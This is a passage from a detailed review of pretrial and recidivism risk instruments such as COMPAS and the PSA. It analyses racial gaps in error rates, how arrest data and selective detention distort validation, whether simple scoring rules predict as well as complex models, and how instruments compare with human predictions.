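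If Black and White defendants had really reoffended equally often and rearrest data missed the difference, the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates could be wider than reported, even though defenders of COMPAS attributed its unequal error rates mainly to unequal base rates. In ProPublica's published data, equal reoffending would require about 12% of White defendants, or 294 people, to be undetected reoffenders. If half of them had a higher-risk score, the false positive rate for White defendants would fall from 23% to 17% (202 of 1,194), while the rate for Black defendants would stay at 45%. The false negative rate for White defendants would barely change.

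The gap in false positive rates would narrow only if fewer than 23% of the undetected White reoffenders had higher-risk scores. That would mean COMPAS rated them as safer, on average, than the White defendants who really did not reoffend, which is unlikely for a score with any predictive value. Undetected reoffending therefore weakens ProPublica's main finding less than it weakens Northpointe's defence.

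Accounting for undetected offending can also remove an apparent bias against White people. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that overstated White people's risk of rearrest relative to Black people's. If 6.9% of the White people who reoffended had escaped arrest, that difference could disappear.

### When a better prediction of arrest is a worse prediction of crime

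Arrest data can also mislead developers about which facts to include in an instrument. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be rearrested.

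An instrument that adds points for the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data. They also proved more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, developers should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held constant, it raises the chance of arrest but lowers the chance of offending, or the reverse. Developers can check the effect on arrest in their data, but to judge the effect on offending they have to make assumptions about unrecorded crimes.

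This is a reason to doubt the item on high-crime neighbourhoods in Andrews's version of the LSI. The item could improve the AUC in a validation study even if it makes the score a worse guide to who will commit a crime. The PSA avoids this particular problem because it does not use geography.

### People who stayed in jail

The selective labels problem changes the error rates even when arrests measure offending perfectly. In the invented county of 1,000 people, 400 had a higher-risk score, and half of them would be arrested again if released. Suppose a judge detains 200 of the 400 at random and releases everyone else.

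| | All 1,000 released | 200 high scorers detained |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 29% (200/700) | 17% (100/600) |
| False negative rate | 33% (100/300) | 50% (100/200) |
| Positive predictive value | 50% (200/400) | 50% (100/200) |

The instrument has not changed, but it appears to produce far fewer false positives because half of the people it wrongly flagged are in jail and missing from the data. If Black and White defendants had the same true false positive rate and the judge did this only to Black defendants, the measured rate would be lower for Black defendants than for White defendants. Treating one group more harshly can therefore make an instrument appear to wrongly flag that group less often.

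Judges choose whom to detain, and they may use information that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, to release only the safer high scorers. If they are more selective with Black high scorers than with White ones, the score will seem to overstate Black people's risk at the top of the scale. Several PSA studies, including those in Fulton and Lucas counties, found that pattern, and selection could account for some of it.

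Rearrest rates may also reflect the conditions of release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a trial in four Utah counties. When the PSA system recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation released some defendants and set cash bail for others. Within two years, 9.8% of those released without bail and 14.0% of those given cash bail had a new arrest. The judges may have set bail for riskier people, or bail and time in jail may have changed what people did. The raw figures can't separate these explanations, and neither can a validation study that pools everyone released from jail.

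### What New York's judges make it possible to estimate

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) developed a way to estimate what detained people would have done if released. They used 595,186 New York City cases, handled by 268 judges, from November 2008 to November 2013. Courts assigned judges to shifts by rotation, so among people arrested at the same time and place, whether a defendant faced a strict or lenient judge was nearly random.

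If one judge released every defendant, the share who then missed court or had a new arrest would show the true rate for all defendants. No judge released everyone, but some released more than 85%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or had a new arrest, separately for Black and White defendants, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. By this estimate, 43.6% of all Black defendants and 34.6% of all White defendants would have missed court or had a new arrest if released. The difference is 9 percentage points, compared with 6.6 among the people judges released.

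They next tested a machine-learning algorithm that did not use race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cut-off so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. They then extended a second set of trends to estimate the share of defendants who were recommended for release and would have missed court or been arrested again. The error rates follow by division. The last four rows below are calculated from the published estimates.

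| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court or have a new arrest | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would do so, and had a release recommendation | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Had a release recommendation | 78% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 65% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 70% |

On average, the machine-learning algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. The gap was 6.7 points for a simpler regression model inspired by the PSA. Changing the shape of the trend line had little effect on either result. Two other shapes gave gaps of 8.0 and 8.6 points for the machine-learning algorithm.

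Arnold and colleagues call this gap discrimination. They average the racial differences in the two error rates, so their measure follows ProPublica's standard in the COMPAS dispute. Correcting for selection does not settle whether to use that standard or Northpointe's. By Northpointe's standard, the same algorithm was not biased against Black defendants, because those it would have detained were more likely to miss court or be arrested again than the White defendants it would have detained, though that estimate is imprecise.

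Almost all of the racial gap in release recommendations was among people who would have missed court or been arrested again. The algorithm recommended release for 65% of White defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants. Among people who would have done neither, the gap was about 2 or 3 points and was not statistically significant at most release rates. In Broward, by contrast, both error rates differed widely between Black and White defendants, although the COMPAS cut-off there also marked a much larger share of people as higher risk.

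If the researchers had used only released defendants, as validation studies do, their estimate for the machine-learning algorithm would have been 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore made the racial gap in New York look smaller but did not create it. San Francisco released a similar share of the people in its PSA study. Fulton County kept 40% of people in jail until their cases ended, which leaves much more room for error in its results.

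The New York method does not address the first problem, because its outcome still includes arrests. If police arrested Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, some of the estimated difference in behaviour would result from policing.

### Correcting the inputs and forgetting old convictions

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) traced the gap to the score's inputs. They built a regression model with 12 inputs common in pretrial instruments. Among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction, and nearly all the other inputs also raised their scores. On average, the model rated their risk 2.5 percentage points higher than that of comparable White defendants.

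The researchers then subtracted from each input the part associated with race among people with the same outcome. This removed the racial gap in scores but made the predictions slightly less accurate. Correcting for selection alone had hardly changed the gap, but it had cut the model's mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions fall from outcomes, by about 12.5%. With both changes, the error was 12.1% lower than the original model's. A court using this method would have to enter each defendant's race, which could violate the law against treating people differently by race.

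Shortening the criminal-history window is a cruder change that needs no information about race. Past convictions and sentences can account for up to 6 of the 13 points on the NCA scale. *How long is long enough* (DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues, 2024) rescored jail admissions in a large southeastern jurisdiction. It is the journal version of the 2023 study that cut the PSA's window to between one and ten years.

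A person whose only record is a violent felony conviction and prison sentence from 15 years ago normally gets four points and an NCA score of 3. With a ten-year window, the same person would get no points and a score of 1. Shorter windows reduced the share of Black people scored as high risk without reducing validity, though APPR's summary gives no percentages.

A shorter window for counting convictions can only remove points, so it lowers the share of people scored high risk in every racial group, as a higher cut-off would. The share of Black people scored high risk could therefore fall without any change in how they compare with White people. The finding on validity is more informative, because if old convictions don't help predict new arrests, a court has little reason to count them, especially when they may partly reflect how police and prosecutors treated people decades ago.

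### Which validation results still hold

The findings on missed court dates are the least exposed to bias in policing, because courts record missed dates. Courts still have some discretion. In the Utah trial, for example, a missed date counted only if the court issued a warrant. Selection can also still affect these findings. But heavier policing is unlikely to explain the San Francisco result that a failure-to-appear score of 4 overstated Black people's risk relative to White people's.

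Findings of no bias in predicting arrests of any kind are much weaker evidence of no bias in predicting crime. This applies to the findings on COMPAS in Broward, the NCA scale in San Francisco and the federal PCRA. All three instruments could be close to calibrated for arrests and still overstate Black people's risk of offending, particularly where drug cases make up many of the arrests. PATTERN overstated Black men's risk of a new arrest or return to custody, and unequal drug enforcement would mean it overstated their risk of offending by even more.

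The Kentucky finding that the NCA scale overstated Black defendants' risk is harder to interpret. Kentucky is one of the 16 states in the study of violent incidents. If its police agencies with more Black offenders solve fewer assaults, that alone would lead to fewer new arrests of Black defendants at the same score. The same pattern would strengthen the opposite finding on Kentucky's violence scale, which understated Black defendants' risk even when risk was measured by arrests.

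Studies of people leaving prison largely avoid the selective labels problem, but the problem with arrest data still affects them fully. Neither problem affects the racial differences in the scores themselves, because researchers can score people who stay in jail and do not need to know what anyone did afterwards.

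## Whether simple scoring rules predict as well as complex models

The PSA, the LSI-R and COMPAS are all algorithms. Such tools differ in how many facts they use and how they combine them. The simplest assign small whole-number points to a few facts. The most complex are machine-learning models, which a computer fits to past cases by trying many ways of combining dozens of facts.

Courts mostly use relatively simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime. Pennsylvania's Board of Probation and Parole uses this system, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They report that the PSA's points seem to be regression results rounded to whole numbers, and that COMPAS seems close to an ordinary regression formula.

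There is good evidence for supporters' claim that simple scoring rules predict as well as complex models. Supporters also claim that simple rules predict better than the tools courts now use. Where they have outperformed COMPAS or the PSA, much of the advantage may come from fitting the rule to local data. Simple rules are not fairer by ProPublica's measure, although supporters claim they are.

### Two facts against 137 items

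Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that simple formulas predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS, as did untrained people. Using ProPublica's Broward County data, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns inputs into a probability, to seven facts about each defendant. It sorted 66.6% of people correctly, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, which is not a significant difference, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* They then cut the inputs to two and got a result almost identical to COMPAS's. The two inputs were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

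Contrasting two facts with 137 slightly overstates how much more information COMPAS uses, because its risk scores use only a fraction of the 137 items. Accuracy is also a weak test. In ProPublica's published data, calling every defendant lower risk would have been right 55% of the time, or 64% with the data error corrected. Two tools that are both about 65% accurate may therefore be equally mediocre.

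In a published reply, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, four of whom worked for the federal courts' administrative office, describe the study as an attack on statistical prediction tools in general as well as on COMPAS. The two-fact result can't support such an attack, because a formula based on age and convictions is also a statistical prediction tool. The result is evidence only against paying for a long questionnaire to predict rearrest.

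### Rules short enough to memorise

Some rules need no formula at all. Rudin and colleagues print one that a computer found by searching for short lists of conditions. It predicts a new arrest if any of these is true:

- the person is a man aged 19 or 20
- the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three priors
- the person has more than three priors

The rule's prediction for the 21-year-old shoplifter from the PSA example, who has one earlier conviction and one pending charge, depends on what counts as a prior. The rule predicts no arrest if only convictions count, but predicts an arrest if pending charges count too, because that makes two priors. At 23, the same person would need four priors for the rule to predict an arrest.

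Rudin and colleagues argue that anyone can see what is wrong with this rule, which they don't recommend using. As printed, it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a clean record, but not for an 18-year-old man with the same record. A similar oddity could exist in COMPAS for years without a defendant or judge noticing.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, used a method called RiskSLIM to produce scorecards that also give a probability. The computer chooses a few facts and whole-number points that fit the data best. For a new charge of any kind within two years, it produced these:

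| Broward County, Florida | Points | Kentucky | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger | 1 | At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 4 prior misdemeanour charges | 1 | At least 3 prior arrests | 1 |
| Any charge in the past three years | 1 | At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |

Both scorecards convert the total score into a probability with the same formula, 1/(1 + e^(2 − score)). A score of 0 gives a 12% probability, 1 gives 27%, 2 gives 50% and 3 gives 73%.

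On the Broward scorecard, the 21-year-old gets one point for age and one for the recent pending charge, which gives a 50% chance of any new charge. The Kentucky scorecard ignores age and counts only past charges that led to a conviction, so the same person gets no points and a 12% chance of a new charge that ends in a conviction. Part of the difference arises because the two scorecards predict different outcomes.

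A short rule also makes it easier for a judge to account for facts outside the database. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge who knows that a tool adds four points for past drug arrests could take off three for someone who has since completed drug treatment. A COMPAS decile doesn't show how much each factor counted, so a judge has no scale for such an adjustment. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the COMPAS score also leaves out the current charge, so a judge has to guess how to combine the charge with the score.

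Short forms also contain fewer mistakes. If staff get 1% of answers wrong and errors are independent, about 75% of 137-item COMPAS forms will have at least one error, compared with 9% of nine-item forms. Many of the COMPAS errors would not affect the risk scores, but 23% of forms would still have an error in the inputs to the violence score, if there are 26 of them, the most that Rudin and colleagues counted. They found people in the Broward data with long records and the lowest possible violence score, including one with 22 past arrests and 40 charges. They could not tell whether staff had made a data entry error or the formula had worked as designed.

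Simplicity doesn't prevent such errors. Rudin and colleagues also describe a California case in which someone typed the wrong criminal history into a simple tool. The court released the defendant, who was later accused of murdering a bystander. A defence lawyer or prosecutor who had checked the score against the points table could have caught the mistake.

### The test in Florida and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison because they tested simple rules, complex models, COMPAS and the PSA on the same people. They used AUC to compare how well the tools predicted six kinds of new charge (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over six months and over two years.

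They call a model interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches a prediction. Besides the scorecards, these included a small decision tree and two kinds of additive model, in which each fact makes a separate contribution that the reader can see on a graph. One of the additive models used 14 facts for the two-year Kentucky prediction. The models they did not count as interpretable included random forests and XGBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. That group also included a less sophisticated method, ordinary regression with many terms.

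| | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,954 | about 250,000 |
| Outcome | Any new charge | New charge that led to a conviction |
| Share with the outcome in two years | 45.5% | 20.4% |
| Share with a violent charge in two years | 21.0% | 3.4% |
| AUC gap between best complex and best interpretable model, two years | 0.003 to 0.017 | 0.007 to 0.009 |
| The same gap, six months | 0.002 to 0.026 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

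A gap of 0.01 means the better model ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly, a difference no court would notice. In Broward, no single method was consistently best over two years, and a plain regression came first for several kinds of charge. In Kentucky, XGBoost came first every time, but by a very small margin.

In Kentucky, the scorecards, which were the shortest rules, predicted less well than the other interpretable models, though one came close to the PSA. That scorecard sorts people only by their number of prior arrests, yet the PSA's new criminal activity (NCA) score was only 0.003 better at predicting new charges of any kind over two years.

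In every other comparison in Kentucky, the interpretable models beat the PSA. The best of them also beat both COMPAS and the PSA on most predictions in Broward. Arnold Ventures partly funded the study, so the funding is no reason to doubt results unfavourable to the PSA.

Wang and colleagues' models had some advantage, however, because they were fitted to people from the same place, over the same follow-up period and with the same definition of a new charge as in the test. The PSA's developers designed it for the time before trial, which averages 109 days in Kentucky, and used data from nine sources, only one of which was Kentucky. Northpointe seems to have developed the two COMPAS scales for people on parole.

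The researchers' own models did much worse when tested outside the place where they were fitted. For a new charge of any kind within two years, the complex models' AUCs fell by 0.035 to 0.060 when they were fitted in Kentucky and tested in Broward. When fitted in Broward and tested in Kentucky, the complex models lost 0.051 to 0.086 and the interpretable ones 0.046 to 0.120. Moving a model reduced its accuracy several times as much as simplifying it did, although the two places' different definitions of a new charge may explain some of the loss from moving.

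Age is one reason the models predicted less well outside the place where they were developed. In Broward, people aged about 18 to 29 were the most likely to face a new charge, while in Kentucky the likelihood peaked in the early to mid thirties. The PSA adds two points to its new criminal activity score for people aged 22 or younger, which fits Broward better. A county that wants better predictions would therefore probably gain more from refitting the points to its own records than from replacing the points table with machine learning.

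### Why accuracy levels off

According to a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 across studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. For instruments used at sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. These tools differ in length, price and design, but few have AUCs far above 0.7.

Chance is one limit on how well any model can predict. In the invented county of 1,000 people, the AUC was 0.75. If everyone with a given score had the same true chance of arrest, equal to the arrest rate at that score, no model could exceed 0.75, however much data it had. Whether someone with a 40% chance is arrested may depend on a lost job or a fight that nobody could have foreseen at the first hearing.

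Arrests are also a noisy record of who offends. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people commit a new offence, and police arrest half of them at random. A tool that predicted exactly who would offend would have an AUC of only 0.79 when tested against arrests, because it could not distinguish the 300 offenders who were arrested from the 300 who were not.

Finally, inputs such as prior arrests, convictions and jail sentences tend to rise together, so once a rule has counted one of them, the others add little. Andrews saw this in Ottawa decades ago, when fitting statistical weights to the sections of the LSI barely improved on a simple count. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a related explanation for the mixed record of machine learning in this field. Such methods gain most from data with many variables, such as text, sound or video, which is more likely to contain patterns that a straight-line formula misses.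 A typical risk instrument uses only age, criminal history, pending charges and perhaps employment.

Complex models gained a little when they had more data. XGBoost led consistently in Kentucky, which had over a hundred times as many records as Broward. Its lead was also sometimes larger over six months, when every outcome was rarer. The bigger gaps in Broward are less reliable. The complex models differed most from one another on property charges, by 0.051, but only about 176 people in the sample had a new property charge within two years, so chance differences in a few predictions could have changed the order.

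Better records may help more than a more complex model. PATTERN, a points scale that draws on prison records, ranked people leaving federal prison better than most of these tools rank defendants. A language model, like the one researchers tried on cases from a Wisconsin trial, can also read police reports or interview notes. Those documents might contain facts that a points table misses, but also the impressions of the officers who wrote them.

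### The dispute over age

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica mistook an effect of age for an effect of race. ProPublica's regression used only three broad age bands, and in the Broward data the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White ones.

To find out how COMPAS uses age, the researchers plotted raw scores against it. Someone with no record before the current arrest should have about the lowest score possible at that age. These lowest scores follow a curve as age rises, whereas they would fall along a straight line if Northpointe's published formula were complete. On the general scale, each extra year lowers the score by 0.056 points up to age 33 and by 0.021 after 50. On the violence scale, each year lowers it by 0.205 points before 22 and by 0.026 after 48.

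They then subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error on the general scale by only 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This is a strong objection to ProPublica's regression but weaker evidence that no racial gap in scores remains to be explained. In the researchers' simplest model, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. If that model recorded race as Black or not, an improvement of this size implies a gap of at least about 0.2 points between Black defendants and others with similar records. That is as many points as a defendant under 33 would gain by being four years younger. The researchers did not have defendants' answers to the questions about work, education and drugs, which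 could account for the gap.

Northpointe defended its guide as informal and wrote that explaining how the formula transforms its inputs was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had suspected. Northpointe also objected that the researchers' models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age, and that they had counted past charges where COMPAS counts arrests. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. When they switched from charges to arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer but still did not reveal the formula.

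Neither side can settle the dispute publicly while the COMPAS formula is secret. The PSA's scoring rules are published, so nobody would need to plot thousands of scores to find out how a two-year difference in age affects a score.

### Simple rules have racial gaps too

A fully transparent rule can still produce the racial gaps in error rates that ProPublica objected to. Rudin and colleagues tested a simple rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. In Broward, its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for White defendants. The gaps for COMPAS were roughly twice as large.

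Age alone can produce a substantial racial gap because the Black defendants were younger, and adding criminal history widens it. Chicago Policy Review reports that Dressel and Farid's formula, which used age and prior convictions, nearly matched COMPAS in both accuracy and bias. Rudin and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same for a short rule using age and priors. A county that replaced COMPAS with such a rule would save money and gain transparency, but there would be about as many false positives among its Black defendants as before.

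Rudin and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the measure. ProPublica had treated age and criminal history as legitimate reasons for a higher score when it controlled for them in its regression, so Rudin and colleagues think it is inconsistent to call unequal error rates unfair when the same factors cause them. But controlling for a factor to isolate the effect of race does not imply that courts should punish people for it. The age rule would still label more Black defendants who do not reoffend as likely reoffenders, and its simplicity makes it easier to ask whether a court should accept that.

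In Kentucky, Wang and colleagues found that one of their scorecards and one of their additive models were close to calibrated for both Black and White defendants, but the PSA's NCA score was not calibrated at its higher values. This agrees with the earlier finding that the NCA scale overstated Black defendants' risk there. Wang and colleagues left out false positive and false negative rates because those require a yes-or-no prediction, so the study can't show whether the new models would have narrowed the gap that ProPublica measured.

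More complex models don't close the racial gap either. In New York City, the machine-learning algorithm that Arnold and colleagues tested had a slightly wider gap than their simpler regression inspired by the PSA.

### What it costs to equalise errors

If many different rules predict about equally well, a court can choose among them on other grounds, including their racial gaps. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this argument in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, drawing on work by Emily Black and colleagues. Evidence from the PSA gives it some support, since shortening the criminal-history window did not make the predictions less valid. But choosing a different rule can't remove the part of the gap that comes from different base rates.

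The National Institute of Justice tried to reward both accuracy and fairness in its Recidivism Forecasting Challenge, a 2021 contest to predict new arrests among people on parole in Georgia. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). For the fairness prizes, it scored entries as (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap), where the gap was the difference between the false positive rates of Black and White parolees. To calculate those rates, it counted a forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of arrest.

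This scoring method can rank a forecast that does not distinguish between parolees above a more accurate one. Suppose that 30% of parolees have a new arrest. An entrant who gives everyone a 30% chance has a Brier score of 0.21 and no false positives, so the combined score is 0.79 × 1 = 0.79. A more accurate entrant with a Brier score of 0.19 and a 5-point gap in false positive rates gets only 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77. Entrants could get a perfect fairness term by never forecasting more than 49%, which equalises false positive rates without helping to tell one parolee from another.

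The same problem affects an experiment that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai published in August 2026. They argue that fairness constraints need not make predictions worse in the way that matters. They trained a regression on the Broward data to predict whether COMPAS had rated a person high or low risk, then trained many variants under two constraints. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to get a high-risk label, and equalised odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

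Under demographic parity, accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. Accuracy here is agreement with COMPAS's own labels, so the drop means only that the new model disagrees with COMPAS more often, which is the intended effect of constraining the racial gap.

The article also gives counts for 1,244 people whose later arrests were known, which allows a proper test. The counts come from data with ProPublica's error corrected. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Black people and the second is for everyone else. The two unconstrained models differ because the researchers ran the experiment separately for each constraint.

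| Model | False positive rates | False negative rates | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, first run | 18% / 6% | 41% / 69% | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 1% / 0% | 95% / 96% | 66% |
| Unconstrained, second run | 27% / 10% | 24% / 50% | 77% |
| Equalised odds | 8% / 3% | 51% / 72% | 76% |

The demographic parity model achieved equality by labeling almost everyone low risk. It labeled only 23 of the 1,244 people high risk and missed 421 of the 441 who had a new arrest, so a court could get nearly the same result without using the instrument.

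The equalised odds model's overall accuracy on new arrests hardly fell, but the model did not equalise the errors, probably because the researchers applied the constraint to COMPAS's labels instead of to arrests. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 5, while their ratio stayed close to 3 to 1. Raising the cut-off on COMPAS had much the same effect. There were 102 fewer false positives and 110 more false negatives, which nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Even on the lowest estimate that Chouldechova cites for the harm of a false negative, this was a bad exchange, though Stevenson and Mayson's median respondent would probably welcome it.

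Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main defence is that arrests are a biased record of crime, so a model that predicts them less well may predict offending better. This is possible, and they acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. But bias in arrests can't justify the demographic parity model, which missed about 95% of new arrests in both groups. That would be an improvement only if nearly all of the arrests were wrong, including those of White people.

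They also report that being Black raised a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19% with everything else equal, including criminal history. That would contradict Rudin and colleagues. But the article's list of variables has no measure of past arrests or convictions. It includes sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and the supervision level that COMPAS recommended. Without criminal history, the estimate can't separate the effect of race from that of a longer record.

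The article also reports that AI "amplifies" bias. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label from COMPAS, and 2.7 times as likely to get one from the regression trained on those labels. The article treats the Broward data as the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS, but they contain the scores that COMPAS produced. The comparison therefore shows that an imitation of COMPAS had a wider racial gap than the original, not that COMPAS widened a gap in the records it was built from.

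## Whether instruments predict better than people

A mediocre instrument may still be worth using if officials predict even less well on their own. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Dressel and Farid's 2018 experiment cast doubt on whether COMPAS does better than people, because untrained people recruited online matched its accuracy when their answers were pooled. Later experiments found that people predicted less accurately than formulas when reoffending was rare, especially if they weren't told which of their predictions had been right.

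### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in a 1954 book that statistical prediction was almost always better than unguided human judgement. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of combining the same facts. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the facts over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. The facts can include an interviewer's ratings, so the LSI-R total is a mechanical prediction even though an officer judged many of the items.

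*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were close. The experts' experience did not affect the overall result, and they did relatively worse when they had interview data.

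Few of those studies concerned crime. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), Tan, Adebayo and colleagues note that, of the recidivism studies in the meta-analysis, the three that tracked accuracy found people and formulas about equally accurate. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, again found statistical methods modestly more accurate overall, and clearly more accurate at predicting violence and other crime.

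Probation officers can override an instrument's result, which allows another comparison between human judgment and the instrument. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, cite studies in which officers mostly used overrides to supervise people more closely, and the changed risk levels usually predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Several of these researchers have built careers on developing and studying risk instruments. Closer supervision may also have prevented some offences, which makes the comparison imperfect.

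### Twenty strangers and COMPAS

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data and recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether that person would reoffend within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right. Another 400 people did the same task with the defendant's race added to the descriptions.

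Individual participants who did not see race were right an average of 62% of the time, ranging from 38% to 80%. COMPAS's accuracy on the same defendants was 65.2%, a small but statistically significant difference. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy was 67.0% for participants who did not see race and 66.5% for those who did, neither significantly different from COMPAS. A bail hearing has one judge, so the individual figure is the closer comparison.

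The pooled answers also had much the same racial gap as COMPAS:

| | Majority vote, race hidden | Majority vote, race shown | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate, White | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| False negative rate, Black | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| False negative rate, White | 40% | 42% | 48% |

Participants who did not know a defendant's race still made more false positives among Black defendants. Tan and colleagues found that the number of prior offences best explained participants' answers, as it did COMPAS scores, and that age came second. Dressel and Farid's short formula uses only these two facts. Showing race raised the participants' average risk rating for Black defendants and lowered it for White ones, but only by about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Since different people saw the two versions, some of that shift could be due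 to chance.

In the Dartmouth study, COMPAS and the participants' majority vote agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Tan and colleagues found that the two agreed on the wrong prediction for 19% of all defendants. They also tried to combine the two sources for the cases where the predictions differed, but their best model had an AUC of only 0.60, and a model without COMPAS reached 0.59. The people and the software apparently made different mistakes, but neither had much useful information that the other lacked.

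### What a yes-or-no vote leaves out

Counting right answers does not measure how confident a prediction is. Bansak (2019) objected in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* that officials use risk scores to sort people into several levels, so the predicted probabilities need to match the actual rates of reoffending. Bansak treated the share of the 20 participants who answered "yes" as the crowd's predicted probability and calculated its Brier score, for which lower is better.

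On this measure, the crowd scored 0.240, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every defendant a 50% chance with no information. A regression and a more complex model, both using the same seven facts, scored between about 0.20 and 0.22. The crowd was overconfident, in that nearly everyone agreed about too many of the defendants.

Treating the share of "yes" votes as a probability could produce some of that overconfidence. If all 20 participants think a defendant has a 60% chance of a new arrest, all 20 will answer "yes", and the crowd's probability becomes 100%. Bansak concedes that Dressel and Farid never presented the votes as probabilities. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use such votes as risk scores, but it doesn't show that the participants judged risk badly. Bansak also compared the participants with newly fitted models and drew no conclusion about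 COMPAS.

### Feedback and rare outcomes

Holsinger and colleagues objected instead that the experiment helped its participants predict. Dressel and Farid had picked out facts known to predict reoffending, and feedback trained the participants as they went along. A judge has to find the relevant facts in a much longer file and may never learn what happened to the defendant.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested both complaints on 645 new participants. The researchers asked for a probability on a 30-point scale, which avoids the problem with votes, and randomly decided who received feedback. They used four sets of cases: any new arrest in Broward, violent arrests in Broward, and two groups assessed with the LSI-R. Participants knew the base rate in each set.

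On the original Broward task, Lin and colleagues replicated Dressel and Farid's finding that people predicted about as accurately as COMPAS. With feedback, participants got 64% of their last ten answers right, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a regression that Lin and colleagues fitted. Without feedback, participants still got 62% right, so feedback explains little of Dressel and Farid's finding.

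Feedback helped participants much more when they predicted violent arrests, which only 11% of the defendants had. They were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time.

The base rate explains much of the difference. Participants tended to overestimate risk, which reduces accuracy only a little when 48% of people reoffend but a great deal when 11% do. At 60% accuracy, participants are wrong about 400 of every 1,000 people. Only 110 of the 1,000 have a violent arrest, so at least 290 of the errors must be false positives. Telling participants the base rate did not correct the overestimation, but repeatedly seeing predictions of violence turn out wrong led them to predict it less often.

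COMPAS's 89% accuracy only matches that of predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence. The test shows that untrained people can do worse than this rule, which uses no information about individuals. Lin and colleagues had to use other measures to find out whether COMPAS or the untrained people ranked individuals' risk better.

### More facts, and the LSI-R

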